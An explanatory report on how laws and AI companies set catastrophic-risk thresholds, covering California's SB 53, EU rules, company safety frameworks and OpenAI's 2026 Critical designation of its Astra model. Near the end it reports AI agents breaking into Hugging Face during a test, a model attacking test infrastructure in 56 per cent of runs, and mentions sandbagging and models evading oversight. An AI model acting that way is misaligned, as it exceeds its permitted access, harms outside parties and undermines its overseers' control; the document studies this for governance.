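# Trigger Criteria and Thresholds for Catastrophic Risk in AI Governance

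## What is a catastrophic-risk trigger, and what are its parts?

A catastrophic-risk trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a response if an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets a given condition. The response may be to add safeguards, report to a regulator, withhold the system or stop work on it. Such rules appear in laws, in AI companies' published safety frameworks and in some proposals for international treaties. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

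It helps to settle the condition early because evidence about AI risks tends to arrive late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too soon may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. With a trigger, people agree now on what would count as alarming and act later only if they find it.

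### Harm, risk and catastrophe

Harm in this field usually means deaths, injuries or financial damage, and severity is the amount of harm. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period, such as a year. Risk is the combination of severity and probability, as Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined it for the experts they questioned in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, but very different risks can have the same expected loss. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of ten million deaths and the certainty of ten deaths a year both come to ten expected deaths a year, yet few people would regulate them alike. A limit on risk therefore normally needs to specify both severity and probability.

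A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software. That capability leads to harm only if someone uses it to attack a bank and the bank's defences fail. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A model can have dangerous capabilities and still carry a low residual risk, as long as its safeguards work.

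Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm above some stated size, and the size varies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares company policies, one of which sets the minimum at a hundred deaths and another at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Existential risk is much narrower. It is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic under either policy but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. They could also tighten the rule that had failed to protect them, which would be impossible after extinction.

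### The six elements

A complete trigger has six elements. If a rule leaves one out, that decision usually falls to whoever is under the most pressure at the time. The table illustrates each element with a hypothetical rule for a country that fears chatbots will help amateurs make a dangerous toxin.

| Element | What the rule-maker must settle | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | What do people count or estimate? | How much more often amateurs complete a harmless stand-in for one step of making the toxin with the model than with a search engine alone |
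| Level | How much of it is too much? | Twice as often |
| Evidence required | What proof counts? | A trial with 200 volunteers, half of them using the model; the best estimate decides |
| Who decides | Whose finding is binding? | The national AI safety institute |
| Response | What must happen next? | The developer may not offer the model to the public |
| Condition for lifting | What ends the response? | Two further trials with safeguards switched on, each giving a ratio below 1.25 |

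Suppose that 12 of the 100 volunteers with a search engine complete the task, and 30 of the 100 with the model. The ratio is 2.5, so the institute declares the trigger met and the developer delays the launch. The developer then adds a filter. In the two repeat trials, 14 and then 13 volunteers succeed with the model, compared with 12 using the search engine each time. The ratios are 1.17 and 1.08, so the hold ends.

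Much of this rule's effect depends on the third row. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first ratio (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 1.4 to 4.6. If the rule had required the whole interval to lie above 2, the same trial would not have triggered it, and the model would have gone on sale. If the rule had required the developer to show that the whole interval lay below 2, even the filtered model would have failed, because its interval in the first repeat trial runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. All three versions set the level at 2 and differ only in how far doubt counts against the developer. Companies have faced this choice in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not *rule out* that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological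 weapons.

Who decides matters nearly as much. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to survey 166 experts, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They agreed far less on what should happen when a threshold is crossed. Most wanted companies to disclose a breach, but whether crossing a capability threshold should determine a pause in development was among the most divisive questions in the survey. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have biased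 the answers in their favour.

The condition for lifting a restriction gets the least attention. Without one, the restriction either becomes permanent or ends whenever the developer judges that it should. Some rule-makers do want permanent bans on certain capabilities, usually called "red lines", which they consider unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

In ordinary usage, "threshold" refers only to the quantity and the level, while "trigger" refers to the whole rule. Some practitioners also include the required safeguards in the term "capability threshold". It is clearer to use that term only for the level of ability and to treat the safeguards as the response.

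### Four quantities to measure

The four main quantities that rule-makers can use for a trigger are the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, and past incidents.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs in training a model. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, but it is only indirectly linked to harm. In a public consultation that ran alongside the expert survey, 25 of 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The proxy may also be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of initial training operations misses those gains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for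 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, therefore recommends using compute at most as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely.

*Capability* is the quantity that companies use most. Testers can measure it now by setting the model tasks, and it is more closely tied to harm than compute is: a model that gives clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen is worrying however little compute its developer used to train it. A capability test leaves out the circumstances around the model, such as who can access it, what else those people would need and how well defenders are prepared. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that in many cases companies' frameworks draw no explicit link from a capability to its potential effect in the world.

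*Estimated risk* directly measures what the public wants to limit, the probability of a given amount of harm. US aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Nobody yet has a reliable way to produce such an estimate for AI. Aviation and nuclear engineers can list the ways a machine fails and assign a probability to each. Drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this cannot be done for general-purpose systems in open-ended use, and they find no consensus on the best available method. However, participants at a 2025 meeting on thresholds pointed out that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss numerical limits. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial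 Intelligence*, favour setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety rather than waiting for better data.

A rule-maker can also combine the last two quantities by deciding how much risk is too much, working out which capabilities would probably bring a model to that point, and then testing for those capabilities. Among Schuett and colleagues' respondents, those outside the private sector leaned towards this approach (0.70), while those inside it were almost exactly neutral (−0.08). The approach is still subject to the uncertainty of risk estimates, but it requires the rule-maker to explain why a capability threshold is set where it is.

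*Incidents* are past events, such as a certain number of deaths, the theft of a model, or a system acting outside its operators' control. A trigger based on incidents is hard to dispute because investigators only have to establish what happened. But it comes too late for anyone the incident harmed. Other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on the same method, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Counting near misses helps somewhat, if small failures give warning of large ones.

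### The Seoul commitments

Companies began to publish frameworks with thresholds in September 2023. On 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of government summits on AI, sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China.

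Their voluntary promise covers all six elements but specifies few of them. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could base the thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and the promise sets no level for any of these. On evidence, they agreed only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Each company decides for itself, with "input from trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. The promise is firmest on the response. In the extreme case, a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold. Work may continue if the company itself judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold.

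A day later, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds of severe risk, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. They named two capabilities that could pose such risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China attended the talks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not listed as a signatory.

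The companies partly kept their commitments. Four more joined, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

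A published framework can also be weak. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability and a severity. Many set their levels using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. (Uplift is how much the model's help improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task.) Most made no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. The criteria are strict for such a young field, SaferAI had helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, and the scores measure documents rather than conduct. Still, a company that copied the best existing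 provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so technical limits do not fully explain the low scores.

A company may also rewrite its own trigger. The Seoul signatories allowed for this and promised to explain their changes publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They also found that outsiders often had no record of changes that would let them tell the difference.

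At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened a discussion among developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account of the discussion, reports no agreed proposal. It lists as open questions how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build consensus on setting them and what to do when a model crosses one.

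Legislators have since given the company frameworks some legal weight. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and violations are harder to establish when a trigger is vaguely worded.

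## How much harm counts as catastrophic?

The severity level is the minimum amount of harm that counts as catastrophic under a given text. Lawmakers, companies and academics have set it anywhere from 51 serious injuries to the end of humanity, and the European Union's definition has no figure.

Three US states share one definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, put it into law in September 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same wording when it was amended in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also adopted it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois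 laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may follow from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Companies that sign the European Commission's accompanying *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) define their own "systemic risk tiers", decide which risks are acceptable and justify both.

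Companies and academics have tended to set the threshold higher. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2024 academic rubric set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk by the permanent loss of humanity's potential rather than by a number of deaths, as did the philosopher Toby Ord later. Under either definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify without mass killing.

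| Text | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Single incident; one of three listed pathways |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | No figure | No figure | Significant impact on the EU market; can spread at scale |
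| European Commission, Code of Practice | Each signatory sets its own tiers | Each signatory sets its own tiers | Signatory must justify its tiers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | – |
| Academic rubric, 2024 | 10,000 dead | $100 billion | – |
| Existential risk | Extinction, or permanent loss of potential | – | Must be irreversible |

The rubric's level is 200 times California's in lives and 100 times in money. Much of that gap may reflect what each level is for, since a low level makes sense where the response is less costly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and report certain incidents, but they have to stop work only if their own framework commits them to stopping. OpenAI's definition covers dangers for which the company may hold back a product,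 which costs far more than a report.

### SB 53 clause by clause

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are the best-known part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the rest of the wording mostly determines which risks qualify. A risk has to satisfy every clause.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, so developers must make the judgement before anyone is hurt. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes negligible ones. The law defines neither word and attaches no probability to them. One developer could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths as material while another dismissed it, and both could claim to be applying the law.

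The phrase "development, storage, use, or deployment" in SB 53 covers dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. A developer has to consider what a model might do inside the company and what a thief might do with a copy taken from its servers. But the clause applies only to frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. It would not cover a smaller model that gave identical help with a weapon. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

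To "materially contribute" to a harm, a model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If a model solves a terrorist group's hardest technical problem and the group then grows and releases a pathogen, the case can still meet the definition despite the group's own guilt. If the model only translated the group's rental contract, the case probably falls outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this standard with an earlier version of the RAISE Act, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That is much harder to show when a criminal causes the harm with the model's help.

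The harm must kill or seriously injure at least 51 people, or else cause property losses of over $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is large enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data should count as well as destroyed buildings. A fall in the value of shares does not count. If a cyberattack costs a company $300 million in ruined systems and $5 billion in market value, only the $300 million counts toward the threshold.

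SB 53 requires "a single incident" to account for the whole total. It does not define where an incident begins or ends, and for harms that build up gradually, this is the most important clause.

*The three pathways.* The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
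- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both that the harm be large enough and that it occur through one of these pathways. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the pathways alongside the casualty figure, as if any one of them were enough.

The list leaves out some large disasters. Suppose a hospital chain relies on a frontier model to calculate doses, and a fault in the model kills 200 patients in one night. The deaths would probably not count, because no one has built a weapon, the model has not escaped control, and a miscalculation is hard to describe as murder or assault. A cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at each step would probably not count either, however much damage it did, because the second pathway requires the absence of meaningful human oversight.

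SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military uses, regardless of the death toll. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

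### Three invented cases

In the first case, a company leaves an AI agent running unsupervised, and the agent breaks into a payments firm and destroys its records. The cyberattack causes $900 million in damage, and nobody is hurt.

In the second case, thousands of unrelated fraudsters run copies of one model without supervising them. The copies carry out 40,000 separate scams with an average loss of $30,000, or $1.2 billion in total.

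The third is a pandemic. A small group with little training gets expert-level guidance from a model, makes a contagious virus and releases it in one city. Three million people die over the following year.

| Case | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act | OpenAI, April 2025 | Rubric, 2024 | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million cyberattack | No, the damage is too small | Possibly | No | No | No |
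| $1.2 billion in separate scams | No, there is no single incident | Probably | No | No | No |
| Pandemic with 3 million deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The cyberattack follows a listed pathway, but at $900 million it falls $100 million short of the threshold. It would have been large enough if it had also shut down an ambulance service and left 51 people seriously injured. And because the definition is based on risk, an attack that happened to stop at $900 million may still be good evidence that the developer had been running a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage.

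It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the attack. Under SB 53, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and lawyers could dispute whether this one had. Developers must also report death or bodily injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control of a model, and any model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer might therefore not have to report the destruction of $900 million of records, even though it would have to report a single injury caused by a model it no longer controlled.

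The scams exceed the $1 billion threshold and follow a listed pathway, theft by false pretence. They fail to qualify only because they don't arise from a single incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered them, because in July 2025 it allowed the harm to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. One gang running all 40,000 scams would easily have fitted that wording. If the fraudsters were unrelated, a prosecutor would have had to argue that the model's repeated behaviour was itself a course of conduct. The EU definition suits the case better because it covers harm that spreads through a model's wide use.

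The pandemic meets every definition except that of existential risk. The deaths occur over a year and across the world, but they all follow from one release, so they are most naturally read as a "single incident". The developer's best defence would be that the information was already public. That defence works if the model only repeated textbook material, but it is much weaker if the model spent several weeks correcting the group's mistakes, which published material can't do.

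### Where the numbers came from

California's July 2025 draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and amendments that September lowered the figure to 50. In a new analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed in several ways to meet opponents' concerns. The lower casualty figure widened the definition, but other changes narrowed it, including the removal of the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The July draft had also covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack and crimes committed with "limited" human intervention, whereas the final version covers these acts only when there is no meaningful human involvement.

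The two versions therefore cover different disasters. A single chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet only the final definition, while a year-long extortion campaign that seriously injured 150 patients, a few at a time, would have met only the July one.

SB 53's findings explain why the legislature acted but not why it chose 50 people or $1 billion. The committee's September analysis explains the choice of pathways. It draws on a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each pathway involves something that used to require an expert. A search engine can lead someone to a page about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can guide that person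 through making a pathogen. This is a reason to single out weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but not a reason to set the threshold at 50 casualties rather than 500.

The agreement among three states adds little support for the number. New York had already passed its own version of the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment the following March. The amendment replaced the original article with one containing California's definition, which Illinois then adopted too. A shared definition spares developers from running a different assessment for each state, but New York and Illinois copied California's definition rather than arriving at 50 independently.

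The EU sets numerical thresholds for models rather than for the harm they cause. According to the working group's report, as quoted by the committee, the AI Act treats a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk by default. Regulators may also consider a model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have to justify their own tiers, whereas California's legislature did not justify its figure.

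California's SB 53 does not provide for regular review of its $1 billion threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, and the Illinois bill gives a state agency the same power. SB 53 also does not adjust the $1 billion for inflation, so the threshold will gradually fall in real terms. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today.

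### Is the line arbitrary?

The 50-person threshold is easy to criticize. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and few would call that a catastrophe for a whole society. The casualty and damage thresholds also fit together oddly. Fifty people against $1 billion works out at $20 million per person killed or injured, while the 2024 rubric's figures work out at $10 million per death. Nothing in SB 53 indicates that either ratio reflects a considered view of how to weigh lives against property.

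The usual defence of a casualty threshold is that every numerical line is arbitrary at its edge but can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive sensibly, even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous. Similarly, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it considers new definitions of who is covered, to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. A casualty figure has some of these advantages. Without one, a company could argue after a disaster that it had understood "catastrophic" to mean something larger.

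The exact threshold hardly matters for the most feared dangers. A contagious engineered virus might kill nobody or millions, but few plausible outbreaks would stop between 50 and 100 deaths, so a developer that takes the risk seriously would reach the same conclusion under either threshold. The choice matters more for cyberattacks, which could plausibly cause losses of a few hundred million dollars or several billion. A lower threshold also covers smaller disasters, which may be the only warning of larger ones.

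Still, the figure of 50 makes SB 53's definition look more exact than it is. Investigators can count the dead after an attack, but the law applies mainly beforehand, when only the developer's own estimate of the risk is available. Whether that estimate is high enough depends on the words "foreseeable" and "material", which the law doesn't define. A court might spend far more time on whether a 2 per cent chance was material than on whether 50 was the right number. The EU's approach avoids false precision and allows regulators to consider harms nobody has listed, but signatories may set their tiers at different levels, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare them.

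### The harms that never form an incident

Some critics object more to what the threshold measures than to where it is set. The committee's September analysis describes many dangers from frontier models, including mass manipulation, job losses, loss of privacy and the concentration of economic power in a few companies. It notes that several, among them deepfakes, bias and the displacement of workers, have already had real effects. SB 53's definition covers none of these dangers in themselves. A law that defines catastrophe by the casualties and property damage from a single event will miss a slow decline in people's ability to tell true from false, even if that decline eventually does more damage than a bombing. The EU definition can cover such harms because it includes effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole.

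There are good reasons to keep most social harms, such as lost trust and job losses, out of a *catastrophic* trigger. Someone has to decide whether a trigger has been met, and there is no agreed way to measure lost trust or to tell when it has become intolerable. Job losses have many causes, and governments already have other tools to deal with them, such as unemployment insurance and competition law. If every serious social effect of AI counted as catastrophic, the trigger would always be met and developers would learn to treat it as a formality. Leaving a harm out of SB 53 does not make it lawful, because the Act's duties add to those in other laws.

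That argument is much weaker for the 40,000 scams. Their cost is in dollars, their method is on the law's list, and their total is above the law's limit. The single-incident clause excludes them, though legislators had broader wording available in the July draft. They could go further and add up all the harm that one model does through the listed pathways in a year.

A yearly total would be harder to establish than the cost of one attack. Investigators would have to connect thousands of cases to the same model and subtract an estimate of what fraudsters would have stolen without it, which a developer could dispute for years. The single-incident clause avoids that dispute, but it excludes a billion-dollar harm if the harm is spread across small enough incidents.

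## Which capabilities set off a response at AI companies?

AI companies base most of their triggers on what a model can do, because nobody can count casualties before a disaster. They watch most closely for the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that one of its models had reached the highest level in its policy, and it released the model two days later.

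### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

A company writing a safety framework starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an engineered disease that kills thousands of people, and works out how someone could cause it. A small group would have to obtain a pathogen, grow it, keep it stable and release it, and each step stops most people who try. Suppose the main obstacle is growing the pathogen, which takes practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from textbooks. A model that could coach a beginner through failed experiments would remove that obstacle, so the company watches for that capability.

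The company then tests the model. Exam-style questions are quick and cheap, and if the model does well on them, the company may go on to slower trials with human volunteers. The company also decides which result will require a response, preferably with a safety margin, because a new model may be much more capable than the last one tested.

Stelling and colleagues describe the response using two thresholds. One applies to a sign of risk, such as the model's score on laboratory problems, and the other to a sign of control, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the framework should commit the company to pausing development or release until they do.

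The company should also be able to explain why that level of control is enough. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it, so the company also has to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filter, which is why frameworks usually pair measures against misuse with measures against theft. For a model that might do harm on its own initiative, the company needs other evidence, for instance that the model is unlikely to try or that monitors would catch it.

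Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around "if-then" commitments of this sort. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter sets for more capable models. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards models at those levels would need. In May 2025 it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material.

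### The levels at four companies

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of these weapons. CB-2 concerns better-funded users with expert support, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to better fit the scenario it fears, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026).

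Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI research. Its February 2026 wording described compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That threshold is harder to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons.

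*OpenAI* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explained when it revised its policy in April 2025 that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well. OpenAI also studies dangers for which it has set no formal levels, including nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

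*Google DeepMind*'s Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody reduces that risk. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with models that might undermine human control. The company tests for early warning signs before a model reaches each level so that it has time to prepare.

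*Meta* built its February 2025 framework around threat scenarios. A model is Critical if it would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios, and High if it would help substantially without being enough. On a plain reading of "uniquely", a model is not Critical if attackers could already do the same thing with other tools, perhaps including a competitor's model. California's law makes no exception for capabilities that a competitor's chatbot already offers. Google DeepMind and Meta may both have changed their definitions since 2025.

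| Company | Level | What the model could do | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help better-resourced groups to make novel, more destructive weapons | Stronger safeguards, some of which Anthropic thinks the whole industry must adopt |
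| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development and before release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody reduces it | Safeguards, and a case for their adequacy before release |
| Meta, 2025 | High | Help substantially with a threat scenario | No release until the risk is lower |
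| Meta, 2025 | Critical | Uniquely enable a threat scenario | Development stops if the risk can't be reduced |

### How much the frameworks settle in advance

Most of these definitions depend on a word such as "significantly" or "heightened", and the company usually decides whether a model meets them. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks in December 2025 reflect how little the companies had specified in advance. Anthropic scored highest and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest. The researchers made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and supported each with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

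The companies scored about equally badly in all four areas. The median score was 16 per cent for identifying risks, 17 for analysing them, 21 for treating them and 20 for governance (who decides and who checks). But a company that copied the best existing provisions would have scored 75 per cent on governance and only 39 on analysis. One explanation is that companies can copy the practice of internal auditing from banks, but nobody has yet worked out how to estimate many AI risks.

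Few of the twelve companies had borrowed these risk management practices. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their listed categories. On loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring required judgement. Anthropic's top score was for a policy it replaced two months later.

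### GPT-6 Astra

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI had to apply its Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for them. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

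On 6 August 2026, after several days of striking test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a much weaker finding than concluding that Astra had the capability, but OpenAI still tightened security for its more capable models. It added isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the models' files and monitoring of their written reasoning. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue.

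OpenAI was also cautious because a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as grounds for stronger safeguards. The company also held back some of its training for several weeks.

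On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

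This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't match either condition neatly. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's public account describes detailed attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. The loose wording led to a cautious decision here, but a company under more pressure to launch could have concluded from the same results that nobody had yet shown attacks on "many" systems.

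After making the designation, OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without being asked. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably to prevent criminal use. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on detecting suspicious accounts. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

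To see whether Astra might act on its own, OpenAI ran a test modelled on the July break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

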